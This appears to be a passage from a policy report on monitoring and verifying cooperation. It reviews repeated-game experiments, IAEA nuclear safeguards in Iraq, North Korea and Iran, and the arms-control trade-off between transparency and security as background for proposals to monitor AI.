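Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, ran such games with 344 students in Pittsburgh. The payoffs had the same proportions as in the earlier example. Two cooperators got 20 cents each and two cheaters got 10 cents each, while a cheater matched with a cooperator got 30 cents and the cooperator got nothing. Some students kept the same partner for a whole game. Others belonged to a group, usually of 14, and played with a random, anonymous member each round. With a δ of 0.9, fear of contagion could in theory sustain cooperation in groups of up to 30.

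Fixed partners cooperated more than half the time, and more often as they gained experience. Strangers who knew nothing about each other cooperated only 7.5% of the time.

Information about partners raised cooperation among strangers only a little. In one version, players learned what their new partner had done in the previous round. In another, they learned the average payoff in the partner's previous match, which showed whether anyone had cheated but not always who. Cooperation stayed below 20% in both versions, and only in the second did it differ significantly from cooperation without information. Neither version showed whether a partner had cheated to punish someone else, which is the weakness Milgrom and colleagues saw in such short histories.

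Most of the students would have cooperated if enough others had, but too few did. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked them how many of the other 13 players would have to cooperate in a single round before they would too. Between half and four-fifths of each group named a number, typically about eight, and the rest said they would never cooperate. Only 26% cooperated in that round, and the rate fell to 4% in the repeated games that followed.

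In *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) got much better results with 160 students at Purdue University. They used groups of only four, a δ of 0.95 and a weaker temptation to cheat. On the scale where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual cheating pays 0, cheating a cooperator paid 1.33 instead of 2. Full cooperation was an equilibrium in all four versions of the game.

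| What players knew or could do | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in all rounds | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only their own matches | 73.5% | 59.5% | 60% |
| Saw everyone's actions, without identities | 70.5% | 58.6% | 59% |
| Saw everyone's actions, with identities | 87.0% | 81.5% | 82% |
| Saw only their own matches, but could pay to punish | 84.5% | 74.2% | 65% |

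A record without identities made no difference to cooperation, while one with identities raised it by 22 percentage points. Unexpectedly, the students stopped cooperating with people who had cheated them but largely ignored what people had done to others. The identities may therefore have helped mainly by letting victims recognise who had cheated them. If so, the result is weaker support than it appears for a third-party monitor, which is supposed to make a cheat lose the cooperation of people he hasn't cheated.

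Personal retaliation can deter cheating in a group of four, where a victim has a one-in-three chance of meeting the same cheat in the next round. In a group of 14 the chance is one in 13, and Duffy and Ochs's games lasted only about ten rounds. A record can deter cheating in a group that large only if people punish those who cheated strangers.

Group size may also explain part of the gap between the two experiments. When Camera and Casari ran their game in groups of 14 without records, people cooperated only 23.6% of the time. But Duffy and Ochs found that groups of six cooperated no more than groups of 14, so the stronger temptation to cheat in their game probably mattered too.

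In the version with paid punishment, a player could spend 5 points to take 10 from the current partner. The theory predicts that nobody will do this, since it costs money and nobody else sees it. Yet cooperators paid to punish 58% of the partners who cheated them. Those who paid cooperated in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 47% for those who didn't. Punishing the cheater seems to have made victims less likely to retaliate against their next partner. But the punishments used up some of the gains, so these groups ended up with less than the groups with identified records.

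### Will people pay for a record?

Unlike in those experiments, players in *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games* (Camera and Casari, 2018) had to pay for the records. In each round, with roles assigned at random, a "seller" could give up 6 points so that a "buyer" gained 12. The 120 students again played in anonymous groups of four, with a δ of 0.93.

Without any records, sellers cooperated 48.2% of the time. In a second version, buyers could pay 1 point, worth 2.5 cents, to add the seller's action to a record that future partners would see for free. Cooperation fell to 37.5%. In a third version, the computer recorded everything and sellers could pay 1 point to see the buyer's record. Cooperation was 49.4%, which is not statistically different from the rate without records.

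People bought little information. Buyers paid to report 33% of cooperative sellers but only 16% of those who cheated, although reporting only the cheats would have exposed them more cheaply. Sellers paid to look up 12% of buyers. When they found that a buyer had mostly cooperated, they were about 42 percentage points more likely to cooperate, while a mostly bad record made almost no difference. Sellers who paid to look may already have wanted to cooperate with deserving partners, so this doesn't show that more lookups would have raised cooperation by the same amount.

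Camera and Casari compare the paid reports to the law merchant, but their experiment left out the damages that give victims a reason to complain. A buyer who reported a cheat gained nothing, and the benefit went to whoever met the cheat next. Buyers rarely reported cheats, as the model would predict. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a record keeper needs victims to be rewarded for reporting than that a law merchant would fail.

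Information may also be more useful when people can choose their partners. Camera and Casari describe a labour-market experiment by Gërxhani, Brandts and Schram (2013), in which employers could tell each other whether a job candidate was trustworthy. Sharing this information helped them recruit trustworthy workers, and both employers and workers earned more. An employer can respond to a bad report by hiring someone else, whereas the sellers had to trade with whichever buyer the computer chose.

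Talking may raise cooperation among strangers more than records of past conduct do. Camera and Casari report that, in experiments similar to theirs, revealing identities raised cooperation by 20 percentage points, while letting groups of four chat freely raised it by 40. This suggests that the strangers mainly lacked a shared plan, which a monitor that only reports past conduct doesn't provide.

### Partners who see noisy signals

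Fixed partners already know who they are dealing with, so the experiments with them vary how accurate the signals are and who sees them. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared three kinds of monitoring with 206 students at New York University. In the first, players saw exactly what their partner did. In the second, the computer showed both players a signal about each of them, and each signal was wrong 10% of the time. In the third, the signals were wrong as often, but each player saw only the one about their partner. All three versions used a δ of 0.9 and the same average payoffs, and cheating a cooperator was worth 1.36 on the earlier scale.

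The first two rows of the table cover the last four games of each session. A lenient strategy is one that doesn't always punish after a single bad signal.

| | Perfect | Public and noisy | Private and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation by players who had just cooperated and seen a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
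| Estimated share using lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Players cooperated significantly more with noisy public signals than with perfect ones. This is consistent with Kandori's theorem, which describes the outcomes players could reach rather than the ones they will choose. The players made up for some of the noise by being lenient. If they had all stopped cooperating after the first bad signal, they would have earned only 37% of the gains from full cooperation.

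Other experiments have produced conflicting results on the effect of noise. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) also found that a little noise raised cooperation, but Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) found that it lowered it. One likely reason is that the 2009 experiment used a single signal that couldn't show which player had cheated, whereas the 2012 experiment used a separate signal for each player. As in the alarm example, noise does more damage when a bad signal doesn't identify the cheater.

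The private signals are more surprising, because Wolitzky's two-period example suggests that honest players will dismiss bad signals as errors. But in the New York experiment, 39% of players with private signals cheated in the first round. With a 10% error rate, a bad signal in that round was correct about 85% of the time, so players had good reason to act on it.

This also means that the experiment may understate the value of a public verdict. Private signals are hardest to act on when nearly everyone is honest, because most bad signals are then errors. A public signal is therefore more useful in an agreement that is working well than in a group of students where many cheat. Even among these students, cooperation in the first round was 12 points higher with public signals than with private ones, a statistically significant difference. The gap over all rounds was also 12 points, but it wasn't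 statistically significant.

### When proof makes people less forgiving

Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested an idea from Awaya and Krishna, who showed that comparing two players' signals can expose cheating. They analysed the choices of 136 students in Konstanz, Germany, who played in fixed pairs with a discount factor (δ) of 0.8. Both players saw a signal about each player, and each signal was wrong 20% of the time.

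In one version, the two errors were independent. In the other, the signals always matched if the players had acted alike, so a mismatch proved that one of them had cheated. This alarm went off 68% of the time when only one player cheated. The researchers calculated that cooperation was an equilibrium only in the second version, because without the alarm it needed a δ of 0.81.

The cooperation rate was 78% with the alarm and 79% without it. The students understood the alarm well enough, and more than half used strategies based on it. When a player had cooperated and the pair of signals could mean either that the partner had cheated or that a cooperating partner had been wrongly reported as cheating, 79% of players cooperated again. When the same pair of signals proved that the partner had cheated, only 33% did. The most common strategy with the alarm was to stop cooperating for the rest of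 the game after the first mismatch.

In theory, better information allows milder punishment, but the students punished harshly when they had proof of cheating and gave partners the benefit of the doubt when signals were ambiguous. Some students cheated even with the alarm, and the harsher response ended cooperation in many pairs. Cooperation fell faster over the first five rounds with the alarm than without it. Parties to a real agreement might avoid this by deciding in advance how long a punishment should last.

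Students cooperated at a high rate even without the alarm, though the theory predicted no cooperation. Before each game, partners could chat for two minutes, and nearly all of them used the time to coordinate. Bao and colleagues suggest that talking may have made players care more about each other. Talking also left less room for the alarm to increase cooperation.

### How much carries over to states and companies?

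We can learn almost nothing about states or companies from the cooperation rates themselves. The students in Duffy and Ochs's study gained 10 cents by cheating a cooperator and took home about $15 to $19 on average, including $5 for showing up. A government deciding whether to break an arms agreement risks far more, takes advice from lawyers and intelligence agencies, and may be constrained by domestic politics. A student who forgives a suspicious signal loses a few cents if the suspicion was right, so we have little reason to expect a government to be as forgiving about a suspected weapons programme.

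Comparisons between versions of the same experiment are more useful, but some apply to states better than others. Governments know their partners and deal with them for years, so the results for fixed pairs are more relevant than those for anonymous strangers. Governments can also talk both before and after a suspected violation, while the students in Konstanz could talk only before a game.

The failures are probably the most useful results for designing a monitor. Students often failed to cooperate even though the computer never took a bribe and cooperation was an equilibrium, and they rarely paid even 2.5 cents to report a cheat. Companies and states might be more diligent when more is at stake, but a designer shouldn't assume that they will report violations against themselves to help others, or punish violations against someone else. The Gujarat audit experiment involved real companies,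 but a regulator backed the auditors, so it can't show whether information alone would have been enough.

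## How do nuclear inspections deter cheating by states?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for several proposals to monitor AI, carried out its first inspection in 1962. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, every member except China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA check. The agency checks through accounting, inspection and surveillance, which are together called safeguards. According to the IAEA, safeguards covered 190 states in 2024, when inspectors made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

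### From a measurement to the Security Council

Under the system described in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a state first declares all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it, then reports each change. For each part of a plant, the IAEA checks whether the opening stock, plus what came in, minus what went out, equals the closing stock. Any difference is called material unaccounted for. It should be zero in a store of finished fuel rods, but it almost never is in a plant that processes powders or liquids, because every measurement is slightly wrong.

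Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, they have less need to measure the contents again. When they visit, they compare the plant's records with the state's reports, then count, weigh and sample the material there.

Every year the Agency announces its conclusions about each state. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful use (Energy Jobline, 2025). For another 92 states, it reached that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

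Inspectors must report any violation they find to the Agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a committee of member states. Under the Agency's Statute, the Board must then call on the state to correct the violation, and must report it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either step.

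### How much must inspectors catch, and how soon?

The Agency designs its checks around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming everything else is ready. The timeliness goals in the table, from the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary, set how soon inspectors should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity.

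| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as for plutonium | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
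| Uranium that is less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors could therefore meet the one-month goal and still be too late to stop a well-prepared state from making the metal parts. The Agency allows itself more than a month if it has already concluded that a state has no undeclared material.

The 2001 edition gives two target levels for the detection probability, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"), and the 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50%. They determine how many items inspectors check. Suppose that N containers hold equal amounts and that a state would have to empty D of them to get a significant quantity. By the Agency's formula, inspectors who want to catch this with probability d must check

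n = N(1 − (1 − d)^(1/D)) containers.

A state could divert 8 kg of plutonium from a store of 200 containers, each holding 2 kg, by emptying four of them. Inspectors would have to check 88 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one empty, 32 for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance. If the state instead took 40 grams from every container, any container the inspectors checked would be short, but they would have to detect that 2% of its contents was missing.

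### When does an inspection deter?

Let g be what a state gains from a violation that nobody detects, and b what it loses, compared with complying, if inspectors catch it. A state that cheats can expect (1 − d)g − db. Complying is at least as good if this is no more than zero, which gives

d ≥ g/(g + b).

If a state would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating undetected, inspectors have to catch half of all violations to deter it. If it would lose four times what it would gain, catching 20% is enough. A detection probability of 90% would deter even a state that stood to gain nine times what it could lose. Avenhaus (2004) derives the same condition in *Applications of Inspection Games*.

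The penalty b can come from losing future cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state that cheats gains 1 and, if caught, loses future cooperation worth δ/(1 − δ), so b is δ/(1 − δ) − 1. If δ is 0.9, b is 8, and a monitor that never raises a false alarm needs to catch only one violation in nine to deter cheating.

False alarms raise the share of violations that inspectors must catch to deter cheating. If a false alarm harms an honest state as much as being caught harms a cheat, the condition becomes d ≥ (g + eb)/(g + b). When b is 4g and the false-alarm rate e is 5%, inspectors must catch 24% of violations, up from 20% without false alarms.

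Avenhaus also finds that false alarms can weaken the inspector's motive to visit. An inspector who is sure that a state complies would rather stay at home, because a visit would find nothing and might raise a false alarm. But if he stays at home, the state will cheat. In equilibrium the state cheats just often enough to make inspecting worthwhile. Suppose that the inspector gains five times as much from catching a violation as he loses from a false alarm, and that d is 90% and e is 5%. By Avenhaus's formula, the state then cheats about 1% of the time. A heavier penalty b lets the inspector visit less often, but it doesn't reduce cheating, because b isn't in the formula.

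The inspector can escape this trap by committing in advance. If he always inspects and credibly announces a test strict enough to deter cheating, the state complies. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of visits and a state that counts them and may divert a little material several times. This inspector also does better by announcing his strategy, which can still leave the timing of each visit to chance.

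The Agency made a commitment of this sort with its Safeguards Criteria, developed between 1988 and 1995, which set how often and how thoroughly to check each type of plant. It has since moved towards separate plans for each state, which save effort where there is little to worry about but leave more to the Agency's judgement.

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) gives a fuller theory that combines the game with the statistical test an inspector uses to decide whether to raise an alarm. This test can be very weak for plutonium.

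### Eight kilograms out of eight thousand

Suppose an inspector wants to detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability while raising false alarms only 5% of the time. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, the alarm threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, because measurement error alone exceeds that level 5% of the time. For an 8 kg loss to trigger the alarm 95% of the time, it must be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The loss must therefore be at least 3.29 standard deviations, so the standard deviation can be no more than about 2.4 kg.

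A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The 2022 glossary puts the expected error in such a plant's accounts at 1%, a figure that dates from the 1970s. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, one standard deviation is therefore 80 kg, which is 33 times too large to detect a theft of 8 kg reliably. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, inspectors would have to set the alarm at 132 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then have only a 6% chance of triggering it. The chance of detection would reach 95% only if the thief took 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs.

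If these accounts were the only safeguard, and a false alarm hurt an honest state as much as being caught hurts a cheating state, b would have to be more than 80 times g.

Checking the material balance every month would make a sudden theft easier to detect. With a 1% error on each month's 667 kg, the standard deviation falls to 6.7 kg and the chance of catching a loss of 8 kg rises to 33%. But twelve tests a year would give a plant with no thefts a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A thief could also take two-thirds of a kilogram each month, and each test would again catch him only 6% of the time. Adding up the twelve monthly differences would raise this to about 10% if the errors were independent. It would help less if a badly calibrated instrument caused the same error every month.

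Accounting alone therefore can't protect a plant this large. The Agency also needs cameras, seals and checks that the building matches its declared design, so that nobody can carry plutonium out unseen. These measures may work very well, but their detection probability is much harder to calculate than accounting's.

### Iraq built its bomb programme somewhere else

Even perfect accounts cover only what a state declares. Before 1991, the Agency could report almost every year that no nuclear material had gone from peaceful to military use, and the Washington Institute describes Iraq as "outwardly in full compliance". After the Gulf War that year, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret weapons programme. The American inspector David Kay gave the US Senate an estimate that it involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, according to Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam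 Almost Built His Bomb*. Early estimates put the programme's value at 5 billion dollars, and later ones at twice as much. According to FAS, an American research group that studies nuclear weapons, Iraq aimed to have its first weapon in 1991.

Iraq kept hiding its nuclear weapons programme even after losing the war. The revised list of nuclear assets that it gave the Agency left out every site built specifically for the programme. The British Iraq Inquiry records that Iraq's foreign minister admitted in a July 1991 letter to the UN that the country had not declared parts of its nuclear work. He denied that this broke any agreement.

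A state that wants to cheat will choose the route where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If they catch 90% of thefts from declared plants but would find a secret plant only 5% of the time, the detection probability that matters is 5%. Deterrence then requires b to be 19 times g, and better accounting at the declared plants doesn't lower that ratio.

Safeguards may still have made a bomb slower and more expensive to build. Iraq had imported some highly enriched uranium as reactor fuel, which the Agency inspected. FAS cites experts who thought Iraq could probably have made a device within 6 to 24 months by seizing this fuel. For years Iraq left the fuel alone and spent billions on producing its own. Fear of detection is one explanation, but the imported stock was small, and a country that wanted several bombs would have needed its own supply anyway. After invading Kuwait in August 1990,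 Iraq began a crash programme to make a bomb from the safeguarded fuel, but the war cut it short. By then Iraq was under an embargo and facing a war, so it had much less to lose by being caught.

The Agency responded by looking for what states had not declared. In 1993 it started a reform programme, which led to a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts the protocol must report on more of its nuclear activities, including its uranium mines, and give inspectors access to more places. The Agency also began taking environmental samples, since dust from a wall or a machine can reveal work that a state left out of its accounts. With these measures, the Agency can check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

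*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by PNNL, an American national laboratory, traces the protocol to events in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa. South Africa admitted in 1993 that it had secretly built nuclear weapons. According to an inspector's account of that period (SIPRI, 2023), it had built seven and dismantled them in 1991 or earlier.

States can refuse to adopt the protocol. For 92 states in 2024, the Agency vouched only for declared material. Of these, 31 had not brought the protocol into force, and the Agency was still looking into whether the other 61 had undeclared material. Other governments therefore learn more from its verdict than they would from a pass or fail, because they can see how much it covers.

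### North Korea was caught and carried on

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. A month later it declared some plutonium, which it said came from a single round of reprocessing in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left behind. By July, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), they had found that the samples matched neither each other nor the declared history of the fuel. The Agency could not rule out that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, and could not tell whether the extra amount would be grams or kilograms.

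More samples of nuclear waste might have settled the question. A United Nations document recounts that the United States gave the Agency satellite images of two undeclared structures, of the kind used to store nuclear waste, that North Korea had tried to disguise by planting trees. Agency officials had briefly visited one of them in September and seen what looked like a one-storey building. They later learned that it also had an underground level.

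On 9 February 1993 the Director General formally requested access to both sites under a rule for special inspections. North Korea had already objected that the sites were military and that the Agency was using information from a third party. In March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and that the Agency could not verify that no material had been diverted. The Board reported both findings to the Security Council.

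Up to this point the system worked much like the monitor in Maggi's model, which announces when a government has blocked it. The Board didn't have to prove that North Korea had taken plutonium for weapons, because refusing access was itself a violation.

In Maggi's model, all the other countries then punish the government that blocked the monitor. But in May 1993 the Security Council only called on North Korea to reconsider. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for about eight years, in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The deal then collapsed, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

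North Korea's nuclear programme is still growing. Inspectors have had no access since 2009, and the Agency relies on satellite images and open sources, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). These revealed a new uranium enrichment plant at the Yongbyon nuclear complex in September 2026. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that the building could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, and that the Agency called such work a violation of Security Council resolutions. Agency members raised concern about the expansion, according to CNA's *IAEA members raise 'concern' over North Korea nuclear expansion* (2026).

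According to the formula for deterrence, certain detection is enough to deter cheating if b, the net loss to a state that is caught, is positive. But a state that is caught may keep its plutonium, and the punishment may hurt it less than the weapon is worth. In that case b is negative, and even a perfect inspector can't deter the state. Similarly, even a perfect monitor can't sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when the discount factor δ is below 1/2.

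The case also shows a limit of the timeliness goals, which cover only how soon inspectors notice that something is wrong. After the first inconsistencies appeared, the case took another nine months to reach the Security Council, while a state can turn pure plutonium compounds into bomb parts within three weeks.

### Does the Agency only inform?

The Agency is almost a third-party monitor in the strict sense, but it is also a judge, because its Board decides whether a state has broken its agreement. The Board can also penalize a state by withdrawing technical assistance, and the General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, can suspend a member's privileges on the Board's recommendation. These penalties are small compared with the value of a nuclear weapon, so deterrence depends mostly on what governments do after the Board reports.

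This may be why the 2022 glossary describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", although it also says that better detection should deter more. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) write that an inspector who wants to detect a violation as early as possible can plan visits from technical figures such as detection probabilities, but to know whether the visits will deter a violation, he also needs to know what the state would gain and lose politically. The Agency can influence d but has little control over g and b.

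Its findings are less public than its annual statement suggests. Detailed reports on individual countries go to member governments, and the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board ends with a request to make one of them public. This matters little for a self-enforcing agreement among those governments, as long as they all receive the same report and know that the others have it.

The Agency's dependence on national intelligence is more awkward, because governments choose what evidence to share and may want a particular verdict. According to an IAEA article about the 1991 inspections in Iraq, national sources held what little extra information existed and passed on "sanitized versions". The satellite images of North Korea came from the United States, which North Korea regarded as its main enemy. North Korea accused Agency officials of having joined a hostile plot.

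The Agency could defend its position in 1993 because its own samples had cast doubt on North Korea's declaration. Inspectors can use intelligence to decide where to look, then check it with measurements that don't depend on the government that supplied it. But these checks require access, which can end suddenly, as it did in Iran when military attacks began in June 2025 (IAEA, 2025).

Governments can also disregard a finding that a state has done nothing wrong. In March 2003 the Agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and the United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. This harms the inspected state as much as a false alarm would. If a state expects punishment whatever the inspectors report, inspections give it no reason to comply.

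## Why do states and firms refuse to be watched?

A state with no banned weapons may still turn inspectors away, because inspectors who can confirm that a military base holds none can also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem, which they call the transparency–security trade-off, is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their arms, even when a limit would leave both sides better off. A company may refuse inspections for a similar reason, because inspectors in its factory can learn how it makes its products.

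### Too little access to deter, or too much to be safe

Most of the models so far assume that the monitor is admitted. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state decides whether to admit inspectors. States A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each period. B may try to arm in secret, which costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is obvious to both states and forces A to concede a larger share. A detects a failed attempt with probability d, which is higher if B admits inspectors, and there are no false alarms. A can also start a fight, which stands for anything from a war to an arms race.

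In a deal, A concedes more than it otherwise would and B doesn't arm. A can offer B enough to stop it from arming in secret if

δ[λ + d(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to arm. With probability λ, B gets W, the value of being armed, instead of P, its payoff if the deal collapses. S is the two states' combined gain from keeping the deal, so it is the most A can offer as a reward. B loses the reward if its attempt to arm succeeds or if A detects the attempt.

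As an invented example, suppose δ is 0.9, which makes the whole prize worth 10. A fight would give A 6.5 and B 3 and destroy the rest. An attempt to arm takes 0.1 from B's payoff and succeeds 10% of the time, and B would get 6 once armed. For the deal to hold without inspectors, A's spies and satellites have to detect at least 31% of failed attempts. If they detect only 10%, B has to let inspectors in.

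When inspections reveal only whether B is arming, a deal is always possible, because B can grant whatever access is needed at no risk. But if inspections also help A in a fight, A may prefer to fight using what it has learned. With these numbers, the deal fails once A's value from fighting exceeds 6.81, because A would then demand so much that B would do better to expel the inspectors and arm.

| Value a fight would shift from B to A, per 10 extra points of detection | Detection needed to deter B | Highest detection that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
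|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | No limit | Yes |
| 0.1 | 37% | 41% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 48% | 26% | No |

The detection needed rises down the table because a stronger A concedes less, which leaves B with less to lose by cheating.

An arms control deal is more likely to survive if outsiders can see the weapons without help, if cheating brings only a small advantage, or if the places inspectors must visit hold few other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on producing nuclear material to be easier to check than a ban on turning it into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, while a state could build the bombs at almost any military base.

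### Which weapons did states agree to limit?

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked, as they had in Germany after the First World War, but Britain's Admiralty objected that they might discover its stocks of war material. Some had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know.

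During the Cold War, a 1964 American proposal to freeze missile numbers required inspections and failed. The later SALT I agreement relied on satellites, which could count missile silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the two sides limited silos and submarines.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The states had other reasons to refuse limits, so not all of that spending can be attributed to the trade-off. The 1964 freeze, for example, would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. But much of the evidence comes from private discussions, where officials had less reason to invent a respectable excuse. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman also report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it was confident the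 Soviets would refuse.

### Three inspections a year or seven?

In the early 1960s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) gives the usual American figure as 20 inspections a year, which came from the idea of sampling 20% of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

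The Soviets withdrew even this offer in 1961. In December 1962 Khrushchev renewed it at two or three inspections a year, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The two sides had spoken informally, without an interpreter. By April 1963, the West was asking for seven and the Soviets were offering three. In a joint letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, raised the idea of a quota covering several years. Kennedy was willing to consider six a year, or even five.

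A rough calculation shows how much the choice between three and seven inspections mattered. The American sample implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If ten of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, seven inspections would have a 53% chance of reaching at least one test, and three would have a 27% chance. By the deterrence condition used for nuclear safeguards, three inspections would deter only a state that stood to lose at least 2.7 times as much if caught as it could gain by cheating. With seven, a loss nearly as large as the gain would be enough. Inspectors who could pick out the most suspicious tremors would do better with either number.

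Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections. On 5 August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where a ban didn't require inspectors on anyone's territory. Underground testing continued and became routine.

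Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion of inspections had some basis, since President Eisenhower had seen them partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Kennedy tried to reassure him in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, offering to accept any reasonable precaution against spying by inspectors on their way to a site. But those precautions could not hide what was at the site itself. Even a way to inspect without spying might not have produced a complete ban, because the two sides had not agreed on how inspections would work and the American military chiefs wanted to keep testing.

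### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

Iran has refused the IAEA access to its bombed nuclear sites since Israel and the United States struck them in June 2025, so the agency can't verify what happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed to it shortly before the strikes. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

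A second war began in February 2026. In June the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said an interim accord between Iran and the United States gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them (The Express Tribune, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). On 9 September the Agency's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The Council discussed the matter on 27 October, but Russia and China oppose the Board's decision and can veto any sanctions.

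In November, Iran told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and insisted that the Agency keep what it learned confidential. Iran promised to resume full inspections once legal and practical conditions allowed. Its ambassador had said in September that the strikes had made it impossible to reach the damaged sites safely.

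*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA Board meeting on 19 November. Citing Grossi, they said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. The IAEA says it could resume work at short notice and has urged Iran to consider gradual steps. Between the previous Board meeting and this one, it inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

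Iran's fear fits Coe and Vaynman's model closely. To account for the uranium, inspectors would have to find out where it is, which an attacker would also need to know. But Iran's president has said that inspections must be part of a wider diplomatic agreement, so Iran can also use access to bargain. A state that was secretly preparing to build a bomb would keep inspectors out too. None of these motives releases Iran from its safeguards agreement, but they call for different responses.

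### Can a monitor see much and publish little?

A third party can check for cheating while exposing fewer of a state's secrets if it inspects thoroughly but reports only whether the state is complying. In Iran, for example, it could confirm that all the uranium was accounted for without telling other governments where it was.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, which was made in the same factory. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. As part of their monitoring, American inspectors scanned the second stage with a kind of X-ray as each missile left the factory, without opening its container. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

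Warheads are harder to check, because the radiation that identifies one can also reveal its design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a sealed system that takes the measurements, compares them with agreed limits (such as a minimum mass of plutonium), and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype. Daley discusses a similar idea for AI chips.

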